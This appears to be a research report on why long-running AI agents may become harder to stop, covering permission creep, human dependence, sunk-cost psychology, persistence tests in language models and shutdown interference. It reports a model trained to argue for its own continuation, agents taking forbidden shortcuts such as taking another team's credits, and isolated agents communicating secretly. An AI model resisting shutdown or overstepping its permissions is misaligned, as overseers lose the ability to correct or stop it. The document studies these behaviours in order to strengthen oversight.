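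Permissions also widen while agents are in use. In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers described in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), 70% said they now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. One explanation, from Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio, is that organisations don't want to disrupt a useful agent, so they plan to restrict it once they understand it better but rarely do. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports that only 43% of organisations with agents in Microsoft 365 had completed a permissions review before deployment.

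None of these surveys follows a single agent through a long run. The closest evidence is about users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Part of the rise may come from people changing a default setting that asks them to approve every action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also describes "approval fatigue", in which people who get repeated requests stop looking closely at what they approve. An agent can then have more freedom in practice even though its formal permissions are the same.

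### Memory, other agents and budgets

An agent that keeps notes for weeks builds up knowledge of how its laboratory works. This makes it better at its job and could help it judge whether an attempt to resist interruption would succeed. But the same notes can reduce its motive to resist, because a successor that inherits them can finish the work.

An agent can do more by working with other agents. Pogorelec notes that some agents can hand a task to another agent, which uses its own credentials, so the first agent benefits from permissions it doesn't have. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies from four other countries, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access that its owners check only at deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on its outputs and trust its actions. In the scenario,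 an outside attacker takes over the agent's access, but an agent trying to keep a project going would have the same access and trust.

Agents can also start working together without anyone planning it. Pogorelec describes a METR investigation of tests at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. This isn't evidence that they did so to avoid interruption.

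By contrast, an agent's budget often shrinks during a run. If the battery agent starts with 1,000 hours of computing time and uses it evenly over 28 days, it has 250 hours left after day 21. Any resistance that takes a lot of computing becomes harder as the run goes on, unless the supervisor tops up the budget.

### When people come to rely on the agent

People's dependence on an agent makes them less likely to interrupt it, even if the agent does nothing to resist. If a company's payments or a hospital's records run through an agent, stopping it disrupts the people who use them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation can keep its legal authority and physical access yet find it increasingly hard to intervene, because it has no workable alternative.

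Suppose an undetected fault in an agent would do 500 points of damage. If stopping the agent causes 10 points of disruption, its supervisor should stop it when the chance of a fault is above 2%. If colleagues have come to depend on the agent and stopping it now causes 80 points of disruption, the chance has to be above 16%. The supervisor is right to count the disruption, but a suspected fault that would once have justified a stop may now go uninvestigated.

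Dependence can also reduce an agent's reason to resist. If the supervisor has become so reluctant to cancel that the chance of cancellation is only 20%, the agent in the table gains 20 points by removing that chance completely. It would lose 25 points by resisting on day 21, so it complies. A low rate of resistance could therefore mean that overseers have stopped trying to interrupt.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) separates several kinds of dependence, including economic, when a company earns revenue from the system; operational, when a service can't run without it; political, when powerful investors want a return; and psychological, when decision-makers have staked their reputations on the project. Only some of these grow as a run gets longer. For example, staff may gradually forget how to do the work themselves, but a company may depend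 on an agent's revenue from the first day.

An agent that performs well can become harder to interrupt because people come to depend on it. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) describes a scenario in which a powerful AI helps with so many things that people become extremely dependent on it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes similar dependence across whole economies, comparing AI to power grids that nobody can shut off without immense costs. Both papers describe possible futures and don't measure how fast dependence grows.

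There is little data on how much people currently rely on agents. In a later study of Claude Code, covering October 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic found that users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it, and that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. But heavy use doesn't necessarily mean dependence, since a programmer who could switch to a rival agent in an afternoon depends very little on any one of them.

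Organisations can limit the disruption caused by stopping an agent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends independent fallback systems, staff who keep their expertise, and tested procedures for switching over. If a fallback cut the disruption in the supervisor's example from 80 points to 20, a 4% chance of a fault would be enough to justify a stop. Short planned pauses would show whether the fallback works before anyone needs it.

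### A model trained to argue for its own continuation

An agent can also cite others' dependence on it as a reason to keep it running. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to treat its continued operation as worth preserving. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers. Each version of the training data had 1,362 examples, and the strongest version gave explicit first-person reasons for continuing, such as the loss of accumulated context, working relationships and unfinished work.

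De la Fuente and Conmy then tested the model in 36 scenarios involving shutdown, replacement and similar changes. A second model talked to it for up to eight turns and scored its self-preservation from 1 to 10. In one scenario, the model was a university help-desk assistant during a move to a new account system. The user repeatedly asked for a short incident note and said they did not want a pitch. The model still recommended keeping itself available, citing its accumulated troubleshooting context and the risks of the transition. This response scored 8, which de la Fuente and Conmy describe as clear advocacy without refusal or deception.

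The model learned this argument from training examples. The instructions for writing them were to cite exactly these losses, admit the conflict of interest, avoid manipulation and accept that humans have the final decision. The experiment also did not vary how long the model had supposedly been running, so it doesn't show that such arguments become more frequent or more persuasive over time. A follow-up could repeat the help-desk scenario with a stated history of one day, one month and one year.

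The experiment does show why arguments for keeping an agent running are hard to judge. In a milder version of the training data, the answers no longer expressed a first-person wish to continue, but they still recommended continuing because stopping would lose context and disrupt users. An assistant with no stake in the decision could give the same advice, and the advice could be correct. A supervisor can't tell from the argument alone whether the agent has a stake in continuing, but can ask someone else to estimate the losses and disruption a handover would cause.

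### Expiry, handover and a longer record

An agent does not have to gain permissions over a long run. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that GitHub already lets applications use access tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named projects. Even with expiring tokens, owners can keep approving additions that are each reasonable but together give the agent more access than it needs.

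*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents are easier to restrict than employees. Companies give people permissions by job role because nobody could reset them for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the necessary permissions when someone assigns the task. An agent can't misuse a credential that nobody issued, however capable it is. This approach works best for short, well-defined tasks. "Find out why this material degrades" could require access to almost any system in the laboratory, so a supervisor would have to divide the project into stages and set permissions for each.

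Handovers can also limit the access an agent accumulates. If the laboratory replaces the agent every week and passes on its files but not its permissions, each successor starts with only the access its stage of the work requires. Replacing the agent sets back the agents' shared goal very little, because work on the report continues.

A longer run also gives overseers more behaviour to judge. Suppose a supervisor thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent is the kind that visibly breaks a rule on 5% of days. After seven days without a violation, that chance falls to about 7%, and after 28 days to below 3%. People do respond to such evidence. In a user study, *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that people became less willing to grant permissions after an agent made mistakes. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users approved fewer actions individually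 than new users but interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to watch the work and step in when something goes wrong.

An agent's record helps a supervisor only if the supervisor can read it. In the survey that Zorz describes, 84% of respondents said they could see how their AI systems access data, but only 49% said they could audit every action an agent takes. Good behaviour with few permissions is also weak evidence about what an agent would do with more. If the battery agent gets access to the funder's email on day 22, its first three weeks don't show how it uses that access, and by day 28 the supervisor has only seven days of relevant evidence. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend widening access in phases and using continuous evaluation to decide when to extend or withdraw it.

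## Why do people keep funding failing projects, and does it bear on AI agents?

The battery project ends early only if someone is willing to end it, and people often find that hard. Psychologists call it escalation of commitment when people put more into a failing course of action because of what they have already put into it. If AI agents share this tendency, they may persist with long tasks for reasons unrelated to what they could still lose.

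### Responsibility for a bad investment

The research began with *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (Staw, 1976). Business students played a financial executive who had $10 million in research money to give to one of a company's two divisions. They then learned how the chosen division had done over the next five years, and divided another $20 million between the two. Some students made the first choice themselves, while others inherited it from a predecessor. The table shows how much of the $20 million went to the division that had received the first investment.

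| Who made the first choice | Division then did badly | Division then did well |
|---|---|---|
| The student | $13.07 million | $9.18 million |
| A predecessor | $9.43 million | $8.35 million |

Responsibility for picking the division raised students' second investment by $3.64 million after a failure but only $0.83 million after a success. If they had invested more only because they still believed, from its financial records, that it was the better division, the increase should have been similar in both cases. Staw's explanation was self-justification, meaning that people invest more to show that their original decision was sound.

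Later attempts to repeat the experiment had mixed results, so the effect of responsibility may be real but is less reliable than its fame suggests. In 2021, Białek and colleagues found no escalation among 365 participants, who just invested more in the more promising projects. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt had mixed results in 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, reports partial support for Staw.

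### Theatre tickets and a nearly finished aircraft

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, tested whether money already spent affects behaviour outside the laboratory. They had a university theatre randomly charge season-ticket buyers the full $15, $2 less or $7 less. Over the first five plays, the people who paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups didn't differ significantly.

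This study is often retold as stronger evidence than it is. The sample was 54 people, and the differences were significant only on a one-sided test, which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction. The larger discount also had no more effect than the smaller one.

Their best-known questionnaire produced a much bigger difference. Students imagined running an airline that had put $10 million into developing a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90% complete, a rival began selling a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 (85%) said they would spend the last 10% of the money. When the company had spent nothing and an employee suggested using its last $1 million to build such a plane, only 10 of 60 (17%) agreed. The result was the same when the new plane would cost $10 million.

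However, none of these versions gives a newcomer the same choice as the original president, who can finish a nearly complete $10 million plane for $1 million. If the plane would earn $2 million, it is worth finishing for $1 million but not building from scratch for $10 million. Some students may have reasoned this way, although the scenario gave them little reason to expect any sales.

When the questionnaire described the company in the third person, 64% still wanted to finish the plane and only 5% wanted to start one. So people also favour continuing when the failed investment isn't their own, which self-justification doesn't readily explain. Arkes and Blumer think people mainly want to avoid appearing wasteful.

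They also draw on prospect theory, an account of choice by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky in which each further loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose losing *x* dollars feels like −√*x*, and sitting through a snowstorm to watch a football game is as bad as losing $36, or −6. If the game itself is worth +6, someone with a free ticket doesn't mind whether they go. Someone who paid $12 goes, because the ticket and the storm together feel like a $48 loss, so going feels like 6 − √48, or about −0.9, while staying at home feels like −√12, or about −3.5.

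Learning the economic rule didn't help. In another question, students were asked to imagine they had bought both a $100 ski trip and a $50 trip that they expected to enjoy more, and could take only one. About a third of students in an economics course whose textbook and lectures had covered sunk costs that semester chose the $100 trip, as did about a third of psychology students who had never studied economics.

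### Money spent or nearness to completion

In the aircraft question, the company has spent 90% of the money and finished 90% of the work, so either could explain people's answers. In 1993, Conlon and Garland gave people separate information about the two and found that completion seemed to drive further investment. In *Too Close to Quit* (1998), they repeated this research with experienced bank managers, Chinese graduate students and advanced business students. Completion again had a strong effect, and the typical sunk-cost effect did not appear.

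One proposed explanation is goal substitution. A company starts a project to make money, but as the work advances, the people in charge gradually come to care more about finishing it than about the profit. If so, progress itself would motivate them, which the formulas for a fixed goal don't allow.

Being close to completion can also be a good reason to continue, because less remains to be paid. *The psychology of project termination* (Meyer, 2013) shows how easily a study can confuse this good reason with a bad one. Meyer asked 482 people with some experience of projects about a project that was expected to cost $25 million and earn a 30% return, bringing in $32.5 million. Its expected cost has since risen to $33.5 million, so the project as a whole will lose $1 million. Once more than $1 million has been spent, however, finishing costs less than the project will bring in. Each respondent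 saw the project at one of five stages, and 64% chose to continue, which Meyer attributes to excessive optimism.

But the loss of $1 million includes money that is already spent. The next table uses Meyer's figures to compare finishing with stopping at each stage.

| Already spent | Still to spend | Recovered by stopping | Gain from finishing rather than stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $28.5 million | $2.5 million | $1.5 million |
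| $10 million | $23.5 million | $5 million | $4 million |
| $15 million | $18.5 million | $7.5 million | $6.5 million |
| $20 million | $13.5 million | $10 million | $9 million |
| $27.5 million | $6 million | $14 million | $12.5 million |

If the money saved by stopping would earn no return elsewhere, finishing is better at every stage. If other projects would return 30%, stopping is better at the first three stages and finishing is better at the last two. Many respondents who continued may therefore have been right, whatever their reasons.

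### What the wider evidence supports

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) pooled the results of many studies in a meta-analysis to compare the explanations researchers had proposed over 35 years. Meyer cites that review and names sunk costs, self-justification and completion as the three causes with the most research behind them.

*On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) pooled about 100 results on how money already spent affects decisions. For decisions about whether to continue a project, the average effect was 0.44 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, the typical person with high sunk costs is more willing to continue than about 67% of people with low ones. The effect varied widely between studies, and training in economics did not reliably reduce it. Some studies did not separate the effect of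 money spent from the effect of how close the project was to completion.

One of their findings bears directly on long tasks. When people decided whether to keep investing in a project, the effect was larger if a long time had passed since the first decision, although it faded with time when they decided whether to use something they had already paid for, such as a ticket.

There are contrary results too. Roth and colleagues describe a computer game in which players spent money sailing to islands and digging for treasure. Most players ignored the cost of the voyage when deciding whether to keep digging. In a large field experiment in Zambia, households that paid more for a water purifier didn't use it more.

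The best evidence from real companies is a study by Guenzel, described in UNSW BusinessThink's *How sunk costs affect firms’ investment decisions*. The study covers 558 acquisitions in which the buyer had agreed to pay a fixed number of its own shares. If the buyer's share price rose before the deal closed, the buyer paid more for the same business. Buyers that paid more in this way were less likely to sell the business later. The study avoids the main weakness of the aircraft question because the difference in cost came from the stock market, not from how much work remained.

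### The Shoreham nuclear plant

Most of this research concerns individuals, but Ross and Staw (1993), in *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, examined an organisation, the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO), which supplied electricity near New York City. When LILCO announced the Shoreham nuclear plant in 1966, it expected to spend $75 million. When it abandoned the plant in 1989, the cost had passed $5 billion and the plant had never operated commercially.

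In August 1983, the crankshaft of an emergency generator snapped during a test, and inspectors found cracks in the other two generators, as Accendo Reliability recounts. LILCO needed two more years to regain permission for low-power tests. By 1983, the county government had also decided that people could not evacuate the area safely after an accident, and it refused to take part in emergency planning. LILCO responded with its own plan, in which its employees would do jobs such as directing traffic. The dispute held up the operating licence for most of the decade.

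Some of the pressure to continue probably came from executives who had backed the plant for years and would have had to admit a mistake. But LILCO appointed a new chief executive in 1984 and carried on for another five years. Replacing the person in charge is a standard remedy for escalation, but Meyer points out that it removes the need for self-justification and only some of the pressures from the organisation.

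The main organisational pressure to continue was financial. LILCO hoped to recover the cost of the Shoreham plant through its customers' bills, but regulators might not allow this if the plant never ran. Abandoning it could have bankrupted the company. The money was already spent, but it was still undecided who would pay, so LILCO had a reason to continue that didn't depend on any error about sunk costs. It gave up the plant under a settlement with the state that let it raise its rates.

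Calleam Consulting's *Denver Airport* blames the failure of the automated baggage system at Denver's new airport on the hubris of senior managers, who made commitments that nobody could fulfil. The project also became "very politicized", according to the management researcher Nicholas Berente, quoted in Zulkey's *When commitment to failing projects is perfectly rational* (2023). *Rethinking Project Escalation* (2022), which Berente co-wrote, analysed 15 large information-system projects and traced their persistence to accepted ideas about what an organisation ought to do, which decision-makers drew on at different stages. Denver finally built a conventional baggage system as a backup, so it could open the airport in 1995 without relying on the automated one, which survived in reduced form until 2005. The backup made it much easier to give up on the automated system, as a fallback would for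 a supervisor who wants to stop an AI agent that others depend on.

### Which causes could carry over to an AI agent?

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) argues that a language model could acquire one human bias, escalation of commitment, by imitating text that people wrote, though its tests gave very different results in different settings. Human writing also contains many warnings against the sunk-cost fallacy, so imitation could push a model either way. People can know they should ignore sunk costs and still fail to, as the economics students did, but a model may not have the same difficulty.

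Completion is the cause most likely to carry over to AI agents, because training can produce something like it even if the agent doesn't imitate people. Suppose the battery agent trains on projects that sometimes become pointless halfway through, and a checking program gives 1 point for a complete report and 0 for a recommendation to stop. In a group of eight attempts at a pointless project, six finish the report and two correctly recommend stopping. Under GRPO, the training method described earlier, finishing gets an advantage of +0.58 and stopping gets −1.73, so training makes the correct answer rarer. Developers can prevent this by giving full marks for a well-founded decision to stop, if they can recognise one.

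This would resemble goal substitution, except that in Garland and Conlon's account finishing becomes more important to people as the project advances, whereas an agent trained in this way would value finishing from the first day. Researchers could tell the two apart using two projects that would be equally valuable when finished and each need five more days of work, but are 20% and 90% complete. An agent that simply values finishing should treat them alike, while an agent with the human tendency would give up more to finish the one that is 90% complete.

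Self-justification is less certain to apply to AI agents. Staw's explanation relies on people's wish to see themselves as competent, and an ordinary reward for completing a task doesn't depend on whether an earlier choice was wise. But developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers. If raters prefer reports that sound confident and consistent, an agent could learn to defend its earlier decisions. A supervisor can test for this more easily in an agent than in a manager, by giving two copies of the agent the same files and telling only one that it made the original choice.

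In the football example, each further loss hurts less than the one before. This pattern has no obvious source in reinforcement learning, because an agent's rewards are added together. A past loss of 12 points lowers the total by 12 whether the agent continues or stops, so it can't change which option is better. An agent could show this bias only if it came from somewhere else, such as human text.

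A manager who cancels a project may lose a salary and struggle to find another job. This risk doesn't apply directly to AI agents, which have no salary or career, although developers may replace an agent that often fails to finish its tasks. Replacement would matter to an agent that needs to stay in use to achieve some later goal, because such an agent has the ordinary instrumental reason to avoid being stopped. A model might also act out career anxiety if its instructions cast it as an executive whose job is at risk.

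The pressures on LILCO as an organisation have no counterpart inside an agent, but similar pressures can affect the agent's owners. A laboratory that would have to repay its funder if it cancelled the battery project might leave the agent running long after the research had stopped being useful. Even an agent that would obey any order to stop could run for too long if nobody gave the order.

### Carrying on is different from refusing to stop

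In nearly all these experiments, the participant is the person in charge. The president of the imaginary airline can finish the plane or abandon it, and nobody has ordered a halt. The battery agent is more like an employee on the project. Its tendency to recommend another week of work might be weak evidence of what it would do if its supervisor said no.

An order to stop could weaken some of the reasons people keep funding failing projects. A manager whose superiors cancel a project doesn't have to admit that it was a mistake, and can blame them for the waste. But the order wouldn't weaken an employee's desire to finish for the sake of finishing.

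Some people do act to prevent cancellation. The nuclear executive whom Arkes and Blumer quote wanted to start building before opponents noticed, so that stopping would look absurd. LILCO fought the county and state for years, mostly through legal and regulatory channels. The programmer Ron Avitzur gives a clearer example of resistance in *The Graphing Calculator Story*. In 1993, Apple cancelled the project he was working on and his contract ended. He was frustrated by the wasted effort and his badge still opened the doors, so he kept coming to the office to finish his part. Apple later shipped the program with its computers.

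Avitzur's past work gave him a motive to continue, and nobody had withdrawn his access. But people tell his story because it is unusual and ended well, so we can't use it to estimate how often staff resist. Most employees presumably stop when their employer cancels a project, including many who would have continued if the decision had been theirs.

Resistance can also be less visible. Meyer cites an argument by Jensen and colleagues that decision-makers hide more bad news as a project nears completion. Hiding it can prevent a cancellation without anyone disobeying an order. Honest optimism can have a similar effect. In the aircraft scenario, people who had already invested put the plane's chance of financial success at 41%, compared with 34% for those who had not.

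A supervisor who watches only for disobedience would miss both. One precaution is to give a fresh agent the same files, ask for its own forecast, and investigate when the original agent's forecast is much higher. Another is to set minimum targets before work begins. Meyer reports that setting such targets worked best when Simonson and Staw compared several ways of reducing escalation in 1992. For the battery project, the supervisor could decide on the first day to stop the work if the simulations haven't narrowed the possible causes to three by day 14. The supervisor could also have someone other than the agent check the result.

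## Do language models persist with failing work because of past effort?

Early tests of sunk-cost effects in language models copied experiments on people, and later tests used tasks closer to the work agents do. Models persist with failing work in some of these tests, but there is usually a simpler explanation than attachment to past effort.

### A model in the executive's chair

Barkett and colleagues ran 6,500 trials with o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The first 2,000 used Staw's task of dividing $20 million between two company divisions, one of which had received an earlier investment. When that division had done badly, o4-mini gave it $4.65 million if the model itself had made the earlier investment and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. Responsibility therefore lowered the new investment by $0.53 million, whereas among Staw's students it raised the new investment by $3.64 million.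 The amount o4-mini gave depended mostly on the division's results. When the division had done well, it received over $14 million regardless of who had made the earlier investment.

The researchers also told the responsible model that managers were watching it closely and that its job depended on sound judgement, which may have made it more cautious. The task is also famous, so the model may have recognised both the task and the answer that counts as a mistake.

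In another 2,000 trials, o4-mini advised an executive who had made the earlier investment. After a failure, it endorsed putting more money into the same division in none of 500 trials. It also endorsed only 12.6% of plans to move the money to the other division, so it was turning down most proposals of either kind.

The results changed when two copies of the model discussed the decision. Barkett and colleagues report escalation in 99.2% of discussions between peers, compared with 46.2% when one copy decided and the other only advised. But they give the same two percentages as the average share of money that went to one particular division. Those averages imply an overall share of about 73%, but the paper reports 48.7%, so at least one figure is wrong. The effect of peer discussion needs to be tested again before anyone relies on it.

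In the last 2,000 trials, the model played a finance executive who had championed a failing division for over twenty years, was getting divorced and had a child's tuition to pay. On average, it gave that division 69% of a $50 million budget. But the character also held stock options tied to the division, so funding it could have benefited him financially regardless of his past support. The experiment didn't test a character with the same stock options but no history with the division, so the results can't show how much of the 69% came from past commitment.

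### Sunk costs in short scenarios

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model read about a failing project, with or without a sentence about earlier investment, and chose whether to continue. Bose varied whether the prompt named the experiment, whether the scenario was a textbook one or an invented one, and whether the model had an agreeable personality, a sceptical one or none. The sentence about earlier investment made no difference in nine of the twelve combinations and changed the rate of continuing by less than two percentage points in the other three, compared with about 35 points in people.

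Naming the experiment led gpt-oss-120B to act out another famous bias, though not the sunk cost effect. In Asch's conformity experiment, people hear a group give an obviously wrong answer and often go along with it. The model never did so in the ordinary version, but it conformed in 83% of trials when the prompt said it was taking part in a replication.

Bose's scenarios made the right choice easy, though, because they stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. The battery agent would have to work out for itself that its project was failing.

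Other tests of this kind give little reason to expect a large effect. Bose cites a 2026 study by Pagliaro in which sunk-cost effects were weak to negligible in all eight models tested. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three older models, including GPT-4o-mini, with questions designed to trigger judgement biases. The triggers shifted the models' average answers by 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points, but the questions covered three other biases as well as sunk costs.

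### Nets half full of crabs

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) adapts a game in which people tend to keep a goal for too long. The player fills fishing nets with crabs, octopuses or fish and scores a point for each full net. Each turn, the player gets a new offer of each animal and accepts one. Switching animals empties the net.

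Suppose a net can hold 20 animals and already contains 8 crabs, and the player can now take either 2 crabs or 5 fish per turn. Filling the net with crabs would take six more turns, but starting again with fish would take only four, so the player should give up the crabs.

The researchers scored each player's persistence as how much better switching had to be before the player was as likely to switch as to stay. An ideal player would score 0. Each model played 40 times.

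| Player | Persistence score | Nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments | −1.68 | 20.1 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has no score because it rarely switched animals. It kept its first choice throughout 30 of its 40 games and switched only once in each of the other 10. GPT-5 used minimal reasoning, so its score may be higher than it would be with more reasoning. Gemini may also resemble people less than it seems to, because its training data could have included the published human results.

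The scores already allow for the value of what is in the net, so most of these models persisted for longer than the remaining work justified. But they may have done so because they tend to repeat their choices, not because of past effort. In the same paper's main experiment, players chose which of six potions to brew, tried to discover the recipe, and lost nothing by switching potions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated its previous choice 93% of the time, compared with 54% for people, although only 7% of its attempts succeeded. GPT-5.4, which played through a web page as people did, also tended to repeat its choices whether or not they worked.

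### Ten steps down a dead end

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) contains the test closest to an agent's real work. The agents searched small collections of invented documents to answer questions such as which organisation the curator of the "Norwick Trials" had founded. One chain of documents led to the answer, and another, about the event's organising committee, did not.

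The researchers started some agents with a record of up to ten searches along the dead end, then gave them 12 more tool calls. An agent counted as switching if at least one of its new searches returned mostly documents from the useful chain. Any long record might distract an agent, so other agents started with an equally long record of searches for unrelated documents. Every model switched every time when it started without a record.

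| Model | Switched after ten unrelated steps | Switched after ten dead-end steps |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 93.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 85.0% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3-Next | 87% | 23.5% |

A dead end in the record made eight of the nine models less likely to switch, beyond the effect of the record's length. The effect was very large in Qwen3-Next and modest in the others. However, the prompt told agents to continue the investigation from where they had left off, which they could reasonably take as a request to stay on the same trail.

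Xiao and Yu also tested whether switching depends on who did the earlier work. They turned the dead-end steps into short notes and described them as either the agent's own work or a previous assistant's. Self-justification should make an agent slower to abandon its own work, but none of the ten models showed a detectable difference. The estimate for Qwen3-Next was in the opposite direction, with 8 percentage points less switching when the work was described as a previous assistant's.

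This comparison could hardly have found an effect for some of the newest models. The narrow margins of error for Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol imply that they switched away from the dead end almost every time, regardless of who had supposedly done the work. But Opus 5 stayed on the dead end in 15% of cases when the steps appeared as a full record of its tool calls, so the form of the record may matter more than who did the work.

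Claude Fable 5's safety filters block invented tool records, so it took only the test with notes, where ownership made no clear difference. It also took part in an exploratory version in which agents did all their own searching, but the search tool steered their first five searches towards the dead end. About half of Fable 5's runs went on to search freely, and it switched in 81% of those. Opus 5 almost always reached the free searches and switched 85% of the time. There was no comparison group, so these figures don't measure how much the earlier searches reduced switching.

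### Persistence without valuing past effort

A language model produces each action by continuing the text in its context, which includes its own earlier actions. If most of that text follows one approach, the model may continue the pattern. Suppose that after *n* steps with one approach, an agent uses it again with probability *n*/(*n* + 2). That probability is 50% after 2 steps, 83% after 10 and 98% after 98. The agent would look increasingly committed as the work went on, even though it placed no value on past effort.

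Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, found evidence that small and older models treat their own earlier responses as examples to copy, and do so more as the context grows. Periodically deleting all but the latest exchange raised the average score of one model, Qwen3-8B, from 54 to 69 across eight tasks, even though the history contained useful information.

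A model can also repeat mistakes that it didn't make. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, showed 11 models wrong solutions, mostly written by other models, and asked for a new attempt. On a set of hard competition problems, seeing one wrong solution cut gpt-oss-20B's accuracy from 52% to 18%. In an arithmetic puzzle, new answers resembled the wrong one in structure even when the model was told it was wrong. Most of these models had put no effort into the failed attempt, so sunk costs can't explain the result. Stronger models were affected much less. On the same competition problems, GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 89% to 88%, and Gemini 3 Pro's stayed at 99%.

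An agent may also persist because it never looks for an alternative. *OdysseyArena* (2026) analyzes 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview on long interactive tasks. In 38 of them, the agent settled early on a poor strategy without testing others systematically. In 13, it repeated invalid actions despite explicit feedback that they had failed.

Training can add to this tendency. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* that developers deliberately instil persistence to improve performance on long tasks. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) shows how this can go too far. On one task, an agent trained on shorter examples succeeded in five of eight attempts. An agent trained on examples twice as long succeeded in three of eight, and its runs lasted nearly twice as long. On another task, the second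 agent often wrote a working script, noticed a minor formatting problem and broke the script while trying to correct the formatting.

Agents can also stop too early. In *UltraHorizon* (2025), some models submitted their results prematurely on long exploration tasks. *Push Your Agent* (2026) reports that even strong agents struggle to keep working until they have completed a large required number of items. These failures are hard to reconcile with a general drive to finish what they start.

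Researchers could distinguish imitation from attachment to past effort by changing what the agent reads about its work. If imitation is the cause, replacing a long transcript with a short summary should make the agent more likely to switch, regardless of the hours listed in the summary. If the agent values past effort, changing "2 hours" to "200 hours" in an otherwise identical summary should make it less likely to switch. Bose tested a similar change in wording and found no effect, but only in one model and with the prospects stated explicitly.

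### Newer models and orders to stop

Newer models have so far shown little sign of valuing past effort for its own sake. Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and the GPT-5.6 models usually left a dead end when they were free to do so, and who had done the work made no detectable difference. But newer models don't always improve on older ones, as Opus 5 stayed on the dead end twice as often as the older Sonnet 4.6.

Even a modest rate could matter on a long project. If the battery agent went down twenty dead ends and had a 15% chance of staying stuck in each, it would have a 96% chance of staying stuck at least once. Its records would be much longer than ten steps, and Xiao and Yu's results don't show whether the effect would keep growing beyond that length.

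None of these tests includes an overseer's order to stop, so they measure persistence rather than resistance.

A long history could still weaken an order without giving the agent any motive to resist. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) describes models that stick to their earlier reasoning when they receive new instructions, even if part of that reasoning is out of date. Wan and colleagues measured "attention", the weight a model gives to each part of its context as it writes. As the history grew, the model gave less weight to the system prompt, which contains its standing instructions, but about the same weight to messages from the user. Attention is only a rough guide to what influences a model, and these were small models. But if larger models behave similarly, a rule given on day 1 that the agent must stop when asked could lose some of its force by day 21. The supervisor would then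 do better to repeat the rule in the message that orders the stop.

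## Do AI agents resist stopping more when progress or stakes are higher?

Some AI models have interfered with a shutdown to finish a task, but this doesn't show whether interference becomes more likely when the task is more valuable or closer to completion. To test this, researchers have to change either the task's value or its progress, keep everything else the same, and compare how often agents disobey, and few tests come close to doing so.

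### Telling an agent that success is critical

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), the most careful test of stakes, tested ten models on seven computer tasks of the kind a company might give a remote assistant. Each task had an official route and a shortcut. In one task, a team is about to run out of cloud credits. The agent can scale down services and request an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Three of the tasks involve an interruption, such as the approaching shutdown of the machine that holds the agent's analyses.

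Each model attempted eight versions of every task three times, for 1,680 runs. Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Some versions had vague rules or allowed the shortcut, but the rate was also 5.1% across the five versions that clearly forbade it. The table leaves out one version, which told agents that someone was watching.

| Version of the tasks | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
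| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Same, with success described as critical | 4 |
| Same, with success described as critical and existential framing added | 3 |
| Rule about the shortcut vague, official route open | 14 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
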